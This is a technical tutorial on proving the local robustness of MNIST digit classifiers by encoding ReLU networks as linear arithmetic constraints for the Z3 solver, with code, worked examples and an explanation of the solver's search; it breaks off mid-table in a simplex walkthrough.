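# Proving the robustness of MNIST classifiers with the Z3 SMT solver

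## The robustness question, MNIST and the Z3 solver

Robustness verification means proving that a neural network gives the same answer for every input close to a given input. For networks that classify MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one way to do this is to write the network and the claim as arithmetic constraints and pass them to Z3, a general-purpose solver from Microsoft Research. Z3 then proves that no slightly altered copy of a given digit changes the network's answer, finds an altered copy that does, or runs out of time.

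### A digit classifier

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer, with no loops. The first layer holds the input numbers. Each neuron in a later layer multiplies each value from the previous layer by a fixed weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. In the hidden layers, which lie between the input and output layers, the neuron then applies an activation function to that sum. Verification work usually uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones to zero. For example, a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and bias 0.1 computes a sum of 0.3 on inputs 0.8 and 0.2, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. If the inputs are swapped, the sum is −0.6, so the neuron's value is 0.

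*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) writes a whole layer as Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Vᵢ is the list of values in layer i, Wᵢ the table of weights and Bᵢ the list of biases. The weights and biases are fixed after training, so apart from the ReLUs, the network only adds values and multiplies them by constants.

The last layer of a digit classifier has ten neurons, one per digit, and usually no ReLU. Each neuron's value is the score for its digit, and the network's answer is the digit with the largest score. Many networks add a softmax step at the end. Softmax, as defined in Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the ten outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The largest score still gives the largest output, because the exponential function always increases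 and all ten outputs share a denominator. A verifier can therefore ignore softmax and compare the scores directly.

*THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, a subset of a larger collection from NIST, the US standards institute. The original images contained only black and white pixels. According to Idiap's *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*, the makers shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which introduced grey levels at the edges of the strokes, and then centred it in an image of 28 by 28. Each image has 784 pixels, so the network has 784 inputs. Researchers usually rescale the pixel values to between 0 and 1.

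### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class. One of the paper's MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons, with a smoother activation function than ReLU, and misclassified only 1.64% of the test images. Changes with a root mean square of 0.058 per pixel were enough to make it misclassify every image in the training set. Larger random noise, at 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors, so testing with random noise would not have revealed this weakness.

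In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use a single weighted sum to explain why a chosen change affects a classifier so much more than random noise does. Suppose an attacker may change each of n inputs by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to move every input by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. If the weights have average size m, the sum then grows by εmn. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, with ε = 0.1 and weights of size 0.05, that is about 3.9. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is εm√n, or 0.14, which is 28 times smaller. ReLU networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work on them. With ε = 0.25, a one-step attack based on it fooled one MNIST network on 89.4% of the altered test images. Goodfellow and colleagues justify such a large ε by arguing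 that MNIST pixels amount to "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still read the altered digits without difficulty.

When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a larger network on such attacks, the error rate on attacked images fell to 17.9%. But that rate applies only to the attack they tested, and a different attack might fool the network more often. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) note in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* that new attacks had broken seven defences accepted at a single machine-learning conference, all of which had looked sound against the attacks their inventors tried.

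In the same paper, Carlini and colleagues measured how far a strong attack falls short of finding the nearest adversarial example. They trained a small MNIST network, took ten test images, and ran a gradient-based attack on each image for each of the nine wrong digits. They then used Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues had built for neural networks, to find the true nearest adversarial example to within 0.001. With distance measured as the largest change to any pixel, 38 of the 90 searches finished. In those, the attack's examples were at an average distance of 0.042 and the true nearest ones at 0.038. These averages are close, but in many single cases the true nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's best. Following gradients leads to a local minimum, which may not be the lowest one, and restarting from random positions did not help much.

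Suppose the closest adversarial example the attack finds is at distance 0.05, but the true nearest one is at 0.035. A tester who limits the attack to changes of 0.04 finds nothing and wrongly concludes that the network is safe at that limit.

### Local robustness

To prove anything, one has to say exactly what "safe" means. Fix a network, an image x and a perturbation bound ε, the largest change allowed to each pixel. The network has local robustness at x if

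for every x′ in [0, 1]⁷⁸⁴ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: class(x′) = class(x).

The max norm ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest difference between the two images at any single pixel. The images x′ that meet both conditions form the input box. In these images, every pixel stays within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1. A counterexample is an image in the box that the network classifies differently from x. Katz and colleagues give the same definition without the limits of 0 and 1, because they applied it to aircraft sensor readings.

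The definition requires the network to give the same label throughout the box, but the label doesn't have to be correct. A network that reads a particular 7 as a 1 throughout the box is still locally robust there. The definition also covers only one image at a time, so a proof for one 7 doesn't apply to the next 7 in the test set. Katz and colleagues define a global version, which compares two copies of the network on every pair of nearby inputs, but they were able to prove it only for small networks.

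The max norm is also a choice. Carlini and colleagues say it is difficult to decide which distance best captures "close", and they use the max norm partly for consistency with earlier work. It suits a solver because it limits each pixel separately, with two simple inequalities.

The box contains too many images to check one by one. MNIST files store each pixel as one of 256 levels, and with ε = 0.1 even a fully black or fully white pixel can take 26 of them. The box therefore holds at least 26⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with more than 1,100 digits. If pixels may take any real value, as in the definition, the box holds infinitely many.

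### Asking for one image that breaks the claim

We can get around this by searching for a counterexample. According to lecture slides from UMass, a statement φ(x) holds for all x exactly when no x exists for which φ(x) fails. To prove that every number above 15 is above 10, for example, we look for a number that is above 15 but not above 10. None exists, so the claim holds. If we test whether every number above 10 is above 20 in the same way, we find 11, so the claim is false.

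To check whether a digit classifier gives every image in the input box the same class as x, we can search for a counterexample: an image in the box for which some other digit scores at least as high as the class of x. Counting a tie as a failure errs on the safe side. If no counterexample exists, the network is locally robust at x. We therefore need a program that can prove there is no counterexample without trying the images one at a time.

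An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula has a solution, given a theory that fixes what its symbols mean. The answer can depend on the theory. For example, Microsoft's *Basic Commands*, part of the official guide to Z3, contains the equations 3x + y = 10 and 2x + 2y = 21. They have no solution over the integers, since 2x + 2y is always even, but they have one over the real numbers, x = −0.25 and y = 10.75. For ReLU networks the natural theory is linear real arithmetic, which covers real numbers with addition, comparison and multiplication by constants. Each ReLU is written as a logical "or": either the sum is positive and the neuron passes it on, or it is not and the neuron's value is 0.

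Z3 is one of the best-known SMT solvers. De Moura and Bjørner (2008) introduced it in *Z3*, a paper presented at a conference on tools for analysing systems, and the abstract mentions software verification and analysis as its uses. Z3 was applied to neural networks later. Microsoft opened the source code in 2015, and development is still active. The Z3 Theorem Prover Project's package listing, *an efficient SMT solver library*, shows version 5.4.1, dated 11 November 2026, as the eighth release since July. Much of Z3's machinery suits the search for counterexamples. Microsoft Research's page on the solver, *Z3*, describes a duality between finding solutions and finding refutations in many of its algorithms, so that work towards one helps with the other.

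A user states the constraints with the command "assert" and then runs "check-sat", which returns one of three answers.

The answer sat means that the constraints have a solution. In a robustness query, that solution is a counterexample, and the command "get-model" returns it as 784 pixel values. Anyone can run the network on these values to check that its classification changes, so a sat answer requires little trust in Z3, though rounding needs some care.

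If Z3 returns unsat, the constraints have no solution, which proves local robustness. There is no image to check afterwards, so the proof depends on Z3's reasoning being correct and on the constraints describing the right network.

The remaining answer, "unknown", means that Z3 could not decide. A guide to the solver hosted on Mintlify lists timeouts and resource limits among the causes. A query can be slow whether or not a counterexample exists, so a long search that finds none should not be read as even mild evidence that the network is robust.

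Each query settles robustness for one value of ε. A binary search over ε can then narrow down the distance to the nearest counterexample. Carlini and colleagues found their minimum distances this way, using Reluplex as the solver.

### Sound and complete

A verification method is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if, given enough time, it reaches a definite answer on every query. A gradient attack is unsound if its failure to find an adversarial example is treated as proof of robustness, as the earlier example with 0.05 and 0.035 illustrates.

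Incomplete methods can be sound. Many of them compute a distance within which they guarantee that no counterexample lies, but they cannot show that an image beyond that distance is safe, even when it is closer than the nearest counterexample. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared such guarantees with the true minimum distances on MNIST images and found a significant gap even for small networks, and a wider one for deeper networks.

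Z3 is sound and complete for ReLU networks in linear real arithmetic, assuming its code has no bugs. Each ReLU has two cases, so a network with finitely many ReLUs breaks up into finitely many linear problems, and standard methods can solve them all given enough time. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case. Even a complete solver may well return "unknown" if it has a four-hour limit.

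This computational burden probably explains much of why MNIST is the usual test case. Carlini and colleagues reached 97% accuracy on it with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, when by their account solvers could soundly handle only a few hundred. The images also need almost no preparation, and early verification studies such as *DeepSafe* (2017) used them, which gave later researchers something to compare against. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification framework for networks that scan an image patch by patch, still uses a handwritten 6 as its main example. The dataset is also hard enough to be interesting. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) found that even a leading defence, trained to withstand small changes to every pixel, remained highly susceptible when the attacker changed a few pixels by a lot.

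## Writing the network and the claim as constraints

A robustness query for a ReLU network needs four kinds of constraint: bounds on the inputs, a linear equation for each neuron's sum, a maximum with zero for each ReLU, and the negation of the property to prove (Urban and Miné, 2021, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*). Albarghouthi credits Pulina and Tacchella (2010) with the first encoding of this sort, and Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, with first treating robustness as a constraint problem.

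The fragments below build such a query in Z3's Python interface. The example is a digit classifier with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 ReLU neurons and ten output scores, or 784-32-10 for short.

### Pixels and the input box

```python
from fractions import Fraction
from z3 import *

def exact(v):
    return RealVal(str(Fraction(v)))

x = [Real(f"x_{i}") for i in range(784)]   # pixels
z = [Real(f"z_{j}") for j in range(32)]    # sums before the ReLU
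h = [Real(f"h_{j}") for j in range(32)]    # values after the ReLU
y = [Real(f"y_{k}") for k in range(10)]    # scores
```

Each `Real` is an unknown, like the x in an equation. When Python runs an expression such as `x[0] + x[1] == 1`, it creates a constraint for Z3 to solve later instead of calculating a result. Every hidden neuron gets two unknowns, one for the sum before the ReLU and one for the value after it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2023) set up their MNIST networks in much the same way in *Using Z3 for Formal Modeling and Verification of FNN Global Robustness*, and Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU with a similar pair in Reluplex.

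Z3 calculates with exact fractions and the network with rounded floating-point numbers, so the function `exact` turns a stored number into a fraction. Fractions are enough because, as Albarghouthi explains, if a linear formula has only fractions as constants and has a solution, it also has a solution made up of fractions.

Let `x0` hold the pixels of the original image, each as a fraction of 255, and let `eps` be the perturbation bound. The unknowns `x` stand for the altered image. Linear real arithmetic has no absolute value, but |x − x0| ≤ ε means the same as two inequalities, x ≥ x0 − ε and x ≤ x0 + ε. Clipping then replaces any lower limit below 0 with 0 and any upper limit above 1 with 1:

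```python
box = []
for i in range(784):
    box += [x[i] >= exact(max(0, x0[i] - eps)),
            x[i] <= exact(min(1, x0[i] + eps))]
```

With ε = 0.1, a stroke pixel of 0.95 may range from 0.85 to 1, and a background pixel of 0 may range from 0 to 0.1. Without the clipping to [0, 1], Z3 could return a counterexample with a pixel value of −0.05, which no valid image contains.

The pixels may also take values between the 256 grey levels of an MNIST file. An unsat answer therefore covers every storable image in the box and many others. A counterexample may need rounding to the nearest grey levels to be saved, and the network may no longer misclassify the rounded image.

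### Neurons and ReLUs

Let `W1`, `b1`, `W2` and `b2` hold the trained weights and biases as ordinary Python numbers, with one row of weights per neuron.

```python
net = []
for j in range(32):
    total = Sum([exact(W1[j][i]) * x[i] for i in range(784)])
    net += [z[j] == total + exact(b1[j]),
            h[j] == If(z[j] >= 0, z[j], 0)]
for k in range(10):
    total = Sum([exact(W2[k][j]) * h[j] for j in range(32)])
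    net += [y[k] == total + exact(b2[k])]
```

A hidden neuron whose only non-zero weights are 0.5 and −1, with bias 0.1, becomes z = 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.1. The equations are linear because training has fixed the weights. If the weights were unknown too, the equations would multiply unknowns together, which linear arithmetic does not allow.

`If` is Z3's if-then-else: h equals z when z is at least 0, and equals 0 otherwise. In SMT-LIB, the standard text language for SMT solvers, the same ReLU reads:

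```
(declare-const z_0 Real)
(declare-const h_0 Real)
(assert (= h_0 (ite (>= z_0 0) z_0 0)))
```

*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also encodes ReLU with if-then-else, and uses the SMT-LIB logic QF_LRA (quantifier-free linear real arithmetic). "Quantifier-free" means the formula has no "for all" or "there exists", so the solver only looks for values of the unknowns.

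An equivalent form lists the two cases:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0).

Both cases include z = 0, which is harmless because both then give h = 0. Bastani and colleagues instead write z < 0 in the inactive case, which gives the same solutions.

Zhang and colleagues avoid case distinctions inside the formula. For each activation pattern they choose, they write the purely linear constraints that hold under it and call Z3 once. With if-then-else expressions, the user writes one formula and Z3 works through the cases, often ruling out many of them at once.

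Albarghouthi states that the solutions of the constraints are exactly the runs of the network. Once the 784 pixels have values, the constraints allow exactly one value for each of the other 74 unknowns, so Z3 is searching only for an image.

### The negated claim

Suppose the network reads the original image as a 7. The query then requires some other digit to score at least as high:

```python
c = 7
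fails = Or([y[k] >= y[c] for k in range(10) if k != c])
s = SolverFor("QF_LRA")
s.add(net + box + [fails])
print(s.check())
```

For local robustness, `c` has to be the network's prediction on the original image. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* uses the true label instead, so an image the network misclassifies counts as a failure even at ε = 0. Both conventions are reasonable, but the resulting percentages measure different things.

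The query leaves out softmax, which would not change the predicted class. Linear arithmetic could not express it anyway, because it has no exponential function. Some claims about softmax outputs can still be written as linear constraints. The ratio of two outputs is e raised to the difference of their scores, so "7 is at least twice as probable as 1" means y₇ − y₁ ≥ ln 2, or about 0.693. However, "the probability of 7 is at least 0.9" has no exact linear form because it depends on a sum of exponentials.

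#### Ties

With `>=` in the query, unsat proves that the original class scores strictly more than every rival throughout the box. Using `>` instead would prove only that no rival scores more, which leaves ties possible. The predicted digit for a tied image depends on how the program breaks ties. NumPy's `argmax`, for instance, returns the lowest of the tied digits.

Researchers treat ties differently. *SART* (2026) minimises the margin over the box and concludes that the network is robust if the minimum is above zero, so a tie does not count as robust. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* looks for a rival with a strictly higher score, so a tie is not a counterexample. Albarghouthi assumes that ties never occur. The verdicts differ only if the smallest margin in the box is exactly zero, which should be rare in a trained network.

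Ties cause more trouble when Z3 finds a counterexample, because Z3 can satisfy `y[k] >= y[c]` by making the two scores exactly equal. The running network, with its rounding, may still classify that image as a 7. Rerunning the query with `y[k] >= y[c] + 0.01` gives a clearer counterexample if one exists. The extra 0.01 should not go into a proof, since unsat would then not rule out a rival leading by less than 0.01.

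The annual competition for neural network verifiers has had the same problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers ran every submitted counterexample through one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a common program for running trained networks. The input had to meet its bounds exactly. If the network's scores missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample kept its points, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

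#### One query or nine

The `Or` above puts nine alternatives into one query, and the competition requires this form for robustness. A user can instead run nine queries, each with a single inequality. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) tested one MNIST image at four values of ε and counted 36 queries per network, which is consistent with one query for each of the nine other digits at each ε.

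Either way, the network is robust if all nine alternatives are impossible. Separate queries can run on separate processors, and they give partial results. If eight return unsat and the ninth times out, the user knows that only one digit is still in doubt. But each query has to work through the same 32 ReLUs again, whereas in a single query Z3 can reuse what it derives about the network for all nine alternatives. I expect neither choice to be faster on every network, so both are worth timing on a few images.

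Bastani and colleagues test only the digit with the second-highest score on the original image. This saves time in a search for counterexamples, but it can't prove robustness, because another digit may outscore the top two.

Their constraint for a chosen rival is also stricter than the one above, since it requires the rival to score at least as high as all nine other digits. This makes no difference when every rival is checked, because if any rival reaches the score of the 7, the highest-scoring rival does too. But when only one rival is checked, an image can satisfy y₃ ≥ y₇ and still be classified as a 9, so finding an image that the network classifies as a 3 requires all nine inequalities.

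### The size of the query

For the 784-32-10 network the pieces add up as follows.

| Piece | Count |
|---|---|
| Unknowns | 784 + 32 + 32 + 10 = 858 |
| Weights | 784 × 32 + 32 × 10 = 25,408 |
| Biases, and linear equations | 32 + 10 = 42 |
| Pixel bounds | 2 × 784 = 1,568 |
| ReLUs | 32 |
| Rival digits | 9 |

The formula is fairly small, and it grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and connections, as Albarghouthi notes, but the number of cases makes it hard to solve. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so 32 of them allow 2³² activation patterns, or about 4.3 billion. Within one pattern, every ReLU is either h = z or h = 0, so the network is a linear function of the pixels. Gokavarapu proves this in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (2025) and describes the network as a collection of these linear pieces, which meet where some neuron's sum is exactly zero.

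A second hidden layer of 32 neurons would add 1,024 weights, about 4% more, and raise the number of activation patterns to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion. Inputs in a small box can produce only some of these patterns, but a solver still has to rule out the others.

### The big-M encoding

Mixed-integer linear programming is the main alternative to SMT for exact verification. Its solvers accept linear inequalities and unknowns that must be whole numbers, but they have no logical "or". The big-M encoding replaces the "or" in each ReLU with an extra unknown a, which must be 0 or 1. If the sum z always lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0, the constraints are:

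h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The two values of a give the two cases of the ReLU. When a = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, and h ≥ 0 means that z cannot be negative. When a = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0. Together with h ≥ 0, this gives h = 0, and h ≥ z then gives z ≤ 0.

For example, if z = 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.1 and both inputs are between 0 and 1, the smallest possible value of z is l = −0.9 and the largest is u = 0.6. For inputs x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2, z is 0.3. Setting a = 0 would require both h ≤ 0 and h ≥ 0.3, so a must be 1 and h = 0.3. If the inputs are swapped, z is −0.6. Setting a = 1 would then require both h ≤ −0.6 and h ≥ 0, so a must be 0 and h = 0.

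The bounds have to be correct. Suppose someone enters u = 0.2 by mistake. For inputs 0.8 and 0.2, the constraints would then require both h ≤ 0.2 and h ≥ 0.3, which is impossible for any value of a. The solver would exclude that input from the search without warning, and if it was the only counterexample, the proof would be false.

Tighter bounds also give mixed-integer solvers a better starting point. These solvers usually begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear problem that is easy to solve but allows values of h that the ReLU can't produce. In the example, the ReLU value at z = 0 is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow h to be as high as 0.36. Some verifiers replace both bounds with one constant M, the larger of −l and u. Here M would be 0.9, and h could reach 0.45. Urban and Miné describe both versions and judge the single constant slightly worse.

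Gokavarapu proves that, given valid bounds, the SMT and big-M encodings of a network are satisfiable in exactly the same cases. The if-then-else encoding is more convenient for a Z3 user because it needs no bounds in advance. Albarghouthi acknowledges that mixed-integer solvers may sometimes be faster, but prefers SMT solvers because they can combine theories. A single query could cover both a network and the ordinary code around it, such as a routine that processes text before it reaches the network.

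### Other layers, distances and activation functions

Many image classifiers use convolutional layers, which apply one small table of weights at every position in the image. Each output is still a weighted sum of pixels. A 5 × 5 table fits into a 28 × 28 image at 24 × 24 = 576 positions, so it gives 576 linear equations with 25 products each, all using the same 25 weights. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* also lists average-pooling, the shortcut connections in residual networks, batch normalisation and dropout as linear. Batch normalisation and dropout are linear only after training. During training, batch normalisation rescales values using statistics that change with each batch, but afterwards the statistics are constants.

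Max-pooling keeps the largest of a few neighbouring values, often four. It needs cases, much as ReLU does. The result m must be at least as large as each of the four values and equal to one of them:

m ≥ v₁, m ≥ v₂, m ≥ v₃, m ≥ v₄, and (m = v₁ or m = v₂ or m = v₃ or m = v₄).

That makes four cases per neuron instead of two. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) encodes both max-pooling and ReLU with either a solver's built-in maximum or a big-M constraint.

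The input box can also give way to other limits on the change. The L1 distance adds up the changes to all the pixels, so it allows a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many. To keep it at or below a limit δ, we can add an unknown dᵢ for each pixel with these constraints:

dᵢ ≥ xᵢ − x0ᵢ, dᵢ ≥ x0ᵢ − xᵢ, and d₁ + … + d₇₈₄ ≤ δ.

Each dᵢ is at least the size of the change to its pixel, so if the sum of the dᵢ is at most δ, the total change is too. This encoding adds 784 unknowns but no case splits. A constraint can also limit the number of altered pixels, but it needs an if-then-else for every pixel.

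Euclidean distance cannot be written as a linear constraint, because it adds up squared changes and a square multiplies an unknown by itself. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* has to switch to a quadratic solver for it. Z3 accepts nonlinear arithmetic, but Albarghouthi warns that the known methods for polynomial inequalities can take doubly exponential time in the worst case. One way around this is to prove robustness in the input box with ε = r. The box contains every image within Euclidean distance r, so the proof covers those images too. However, the box's corners can lie up to √784 × r, or 28r, from the original image, so a counterexample in the box may be much farther away than r and therefore not count.

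Linear arithmetic can only enclose smooth curves such as sigmoid and tanh. Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), always increases, so its values at the two ends of an interval bound its values in between. Albarghouthi cuts the curve at −1, 0 and 1. For z between 0 and 1, for example, the constraints allow any output from 0.5 to 0.73. The same method works for tanh, which also always increases.

An unsat answer from such an encoding is a proof, because the constraints allow everything the network can do. A sat answer may be a false alarm, since Z3 can assign an output of 0.7 where the real sigmoid gives 0.55. Using more intervals makes false alarms rarer but adds cases. With the four intervals above, 32 neurons have 4³² combinations, the same number as 64 ReLUs. Pulina and Tacchella refined their intervals whenever a false alarm appeared. Urban and Miné report that on a network with three hidden neurons,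 ten times the precision made the encoding a hundred times larger.

### Checking the encoding against the network

Dedicated verifiers read the network from the same file used to run it. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a file format for their queries that deliberately leaves the network out, so that nobody has to verify a rewritten copy. A Z3 user rewrites the network as constraints, and a mistake in them can produce a false proof. If two constraints accidentally contradict each other, Z3 returns unsat for every image and every ε, and the network looks perfectly robust.

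Every user should therefore fix the pixels to a test image, leave out the negated claim, and compare Z3's scores with the network's:

```python
t = Solver()
t.add(net)
t.add([x[i] == exact(x0[i]) for i in range(784)])
print(t.check())
m = t.model()
print([float(m.eval(y[k]).as_fraction()) for k in range(10)])
```

Z3 should return sat quickly, because fixing the pixels determines the output of every ReLU. The ten scores should match the network's scores before softmax, apart from small rounding differences.

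A mismatch usually points to a simple error. Keras stores its weight tables with one row per input, but the code above expects one row per neuron. In a 784-32-10 network the wrong orientation causes an indexing error, but between two hidden layers of equal size it gives wrong scores without raising an error. Missing scaling is another common cause. Many training scripts subtract the average brightness from each pixel and divide by the standard deviation. The query needs the same step, which is linear, or Z3 will analyse the network on inputs scaled differently from its training data. It is best to test several images of different digits, so that most of the ReLUs are active in some tests and inactive in others.

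Two more quick tests check the box and the claim. With ε = 0, the full query must return unsat, because the original image is the only one in the box and the network classifies it as `c`. The second test sets ε = 1, which allows every possible image, and fixes the pixels to a test image that the network classifies as a different digit. The query must then return sat.

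## How Z3 decides the query, with a worked example

Z3 uses two components to decide a robustness query. One picks a case for each ReLU, active or inactive, and the other checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. If they don't, Z3 records the reason and skips every other combination of cases that would fail for the same reason. A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand.

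### A two-input network

The network has two pixels, two hidden neurons and two scores:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score A = h₁, score B = h₂ + 0.2

On the image (0.8, 0.3), the two sums are 0.5 and 0.1, so class A wins by 0.5 to 0.3. With ε = 0.08, the input box allows x₁ from 0.72 to 0.88 and x₂ from 0.22 to 0.38.

Two ReLUs have four activation patterns, but only two are possible in the box. The first neuron's sum is at least 0.72 − 0.38 = 0.34, so that neuron is always active and h₁ = x₁ − x₂. The second neuron's sum ranges from −0.06 to 0.26, so that neuron is unstable, meaning it is active for some images in the box and inactive for others.

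In a counterexample, score B is at least as high as score A. If the second neuron is active, this means x₁ + x₂ − 0.8 ≥ x₁ − x₂, which simplifies to x₂ ≥ 0.4, but x₂ is at most 0.38. If the second neuron is inactive, score B is 0.2, so x₁ − x₂ would have to be at most 0.2, but it is at least 0.34. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the network is locally robust here.

The same query in Z3:

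```python
from z3 import *

def query(eps):
    x1, x2, h1, h2 = Reals("x1 x2 h1 h2")
    e = RealVal(eps)
    s = SolverFor("QF_LRA")
    s.add(x1 >= Q(8, 10) - e, x1 <= Q(8, 10) + e)
    s.add(x2 >= Q(3, 10) - e, x2 <= Q(3, 10) + e)
    s.add(h1 == If(x1 - x2 >= 0, x1 - x2, 0))
    s.add(h2 == If(x1 + x2 - 1 >= 0, x1 + x2 - 1, 0))
    s.add(h2 + Q(2, 10) >= h1)
    return s.check()

for eps in ["0.08", "0.0999", "0.1", "0.12"]:
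    print(eps, query(eps))
```

Z3 should return unsat, unsat, sat and sat. `Q(8, 10)` is the exact fraction 8/10, and writing ε as a string keeps it exact too.

### The search loop

The method is called DPLL(T). DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, is a search procedure from the 1960s for formulas made of true-or-false variables. T stands for the theory, which here is linear real arithmetic. Z3's developers now usually call the method CDCL(T), after conflict-driven clause learning, the main improvement to DPLL.

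Z3 first gives every comparison in the query a true-or-false label. Let p stand for x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0. The second ReLU then becomes two clauses, which are statements joined by "or":

(not p) or h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1

p or h₂ = 0

The SAT engine works only with the labels. It assigns true or false to them one at a time and passes the resulting comparisons to the arithmetic solver. Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues list the solver's possible results in *Z3 Internals (Draft)*: the comparisons have a solution, some of them contradict each other, another comparison follows from them, or the search needs a new case split. A ReLU query over the reals does not need these extra splits, which integer arithmetic requires.

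On the example with ε = 0.08, the loop can run as follows.

1. The box and the negated claim offer no alternatives, so the engine sets them to true at the start.
2. The arithmetic solver works out from the box that x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.34. The first neuron's comparison, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, must therefore be true, and the engine sets h₁ = x₁ − x₂ without guessing.
3. The engine guesses that the second neuron is active. The arithmetic solver finds a contradiction between this guess, the negated claim and x₂ ≤ 0.38. Only the guess can change, so Z3 learns the clause "the second neuron is not active".
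4. The engine withdraws the guess, and the new clause makes the second neuron inactive. The arithmetic solver finds another contradiction. There is no guess left to withdraw, so the answer is unsat.

Step 2 is called theory propagation. Dutertre and de Moura (2006), in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*, tried three amounts of it in one of their earlier solvers. Finding every comparison that follows took too long, and finding none also worked poorly. A quick method that finds some of them was clearly the best.

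### What a learned clause rules out

The learned clause saves little work in a network with one unstable neuron, but it can save a great deal in the 784-32-10 network from the previous section. Suppose the engine has chosen cases for 20 of the 32 neurons when the arithmetic solver finds a contradiction. A clause that lists all 20 choices would rule out only the 2¹² = 4,096 patterns that share them. If the contradiction arises whenever neurons 3, 8 and 17 are all active, Z3 instead learns a clause requiring at least one of these three to be inactive, which rules out an eighth of all patterns, or about 537 million.

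Z3 also uses the clause to decide how far to go back. If it guessed the states of neurons 3 and 8 early and neuron 17 much later, it can return to the point just after the first two guesses and set neuron 17 to inactive there, skipping the unrelated guesses in between.

Short explanations are therefore valuable. Dutertre and de Moura's method returns minimal ones, meaning that removing any one constraint would leave a set that has a solution, though a different explanation may still be shorter. They report that two solvers that produced minimal explanations improved dramatically on a predecessor that did not.

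Basic clause learning combines only comparisons that already occur in the query. For a ReLU network, it can learn that two neurons are never active together, but not a new inequality such as h₃ + h₈ ≤ 1. Bjørner and colleagues give an arithmetic formula with 100 links, each offering two routes to the next. The formula has no short proof using only the existing comparisons, but it does have one if the solver may add new comparisons that skip over the links.

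### Simplex without an objective

Once Z3 has assigned a case to every ReLU, the remaining constraints are linear. *Arithmetic Reasoning in Z3*, a lecture from the Z3 project, lists such problems as solvable in polynomial time. Z3 solves them with a form of simplex, an algorithm best known for maximising or minimising a quantity under linear constraints. Here Z3 uses it to find any solution that satisfies the constraints.

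Dutertre and de Moura designed the version of simplex that Z3 uses. *Reluplex* changes simplex so that it can handle a ReLU before choosing a case. Z3 chooses cases outside simplex, so its simplex never handles a ReLU.

The first step is to name each sum that occurs in a comparison, so that every comparison becomes a limit on a single variable. In the example, with h₁ already replaced by x₁ − x₂, three names are enough:

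g = h₂ − x₁ − x₂

d = x₁ − x₂ − h₂

s = x₁ + x₂

A counterexample needs d ≤ 0.2. The second neuron is either active, with s ≥ 1 and g = −1, or inactive, with s < 1 and h₂ = 0. The three equations hold in both cases, and only the limits change.

The variables on the right of the equations (called nonbasic) always stay within their limits, and the solver calculates the ones on the left (basic) from them. The procedure then repeats three steps:

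- Find a left-hand variable that is outside its limits. If there is none, the current values are a solution.
- In its equation, find a right-hand variable that can move in the direction that helps. If there is none, the constraints have no solution.
- Swap the two variables by rearranging the equation, substitute the result into the other equations, and set the variable that was outside its limits to the limit it broke. This swap is a pivot.

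When several variables are candidates, the solver takes the first in a fixed order. Dutertre and de Moura prove that the procedure always ends under this rule. The run below uses the order h₂, x₂, x₁, g, d, s, with the second neuron active and ε = 0.08. At the start, x₁ and x₂ are at their lower limits, and h₂, which has no limits in this case, is 0.

| | x₁ | x₂ | h₂ | g (must be −1) | d (at most 0.2) | s (at least 1) |
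|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.94 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
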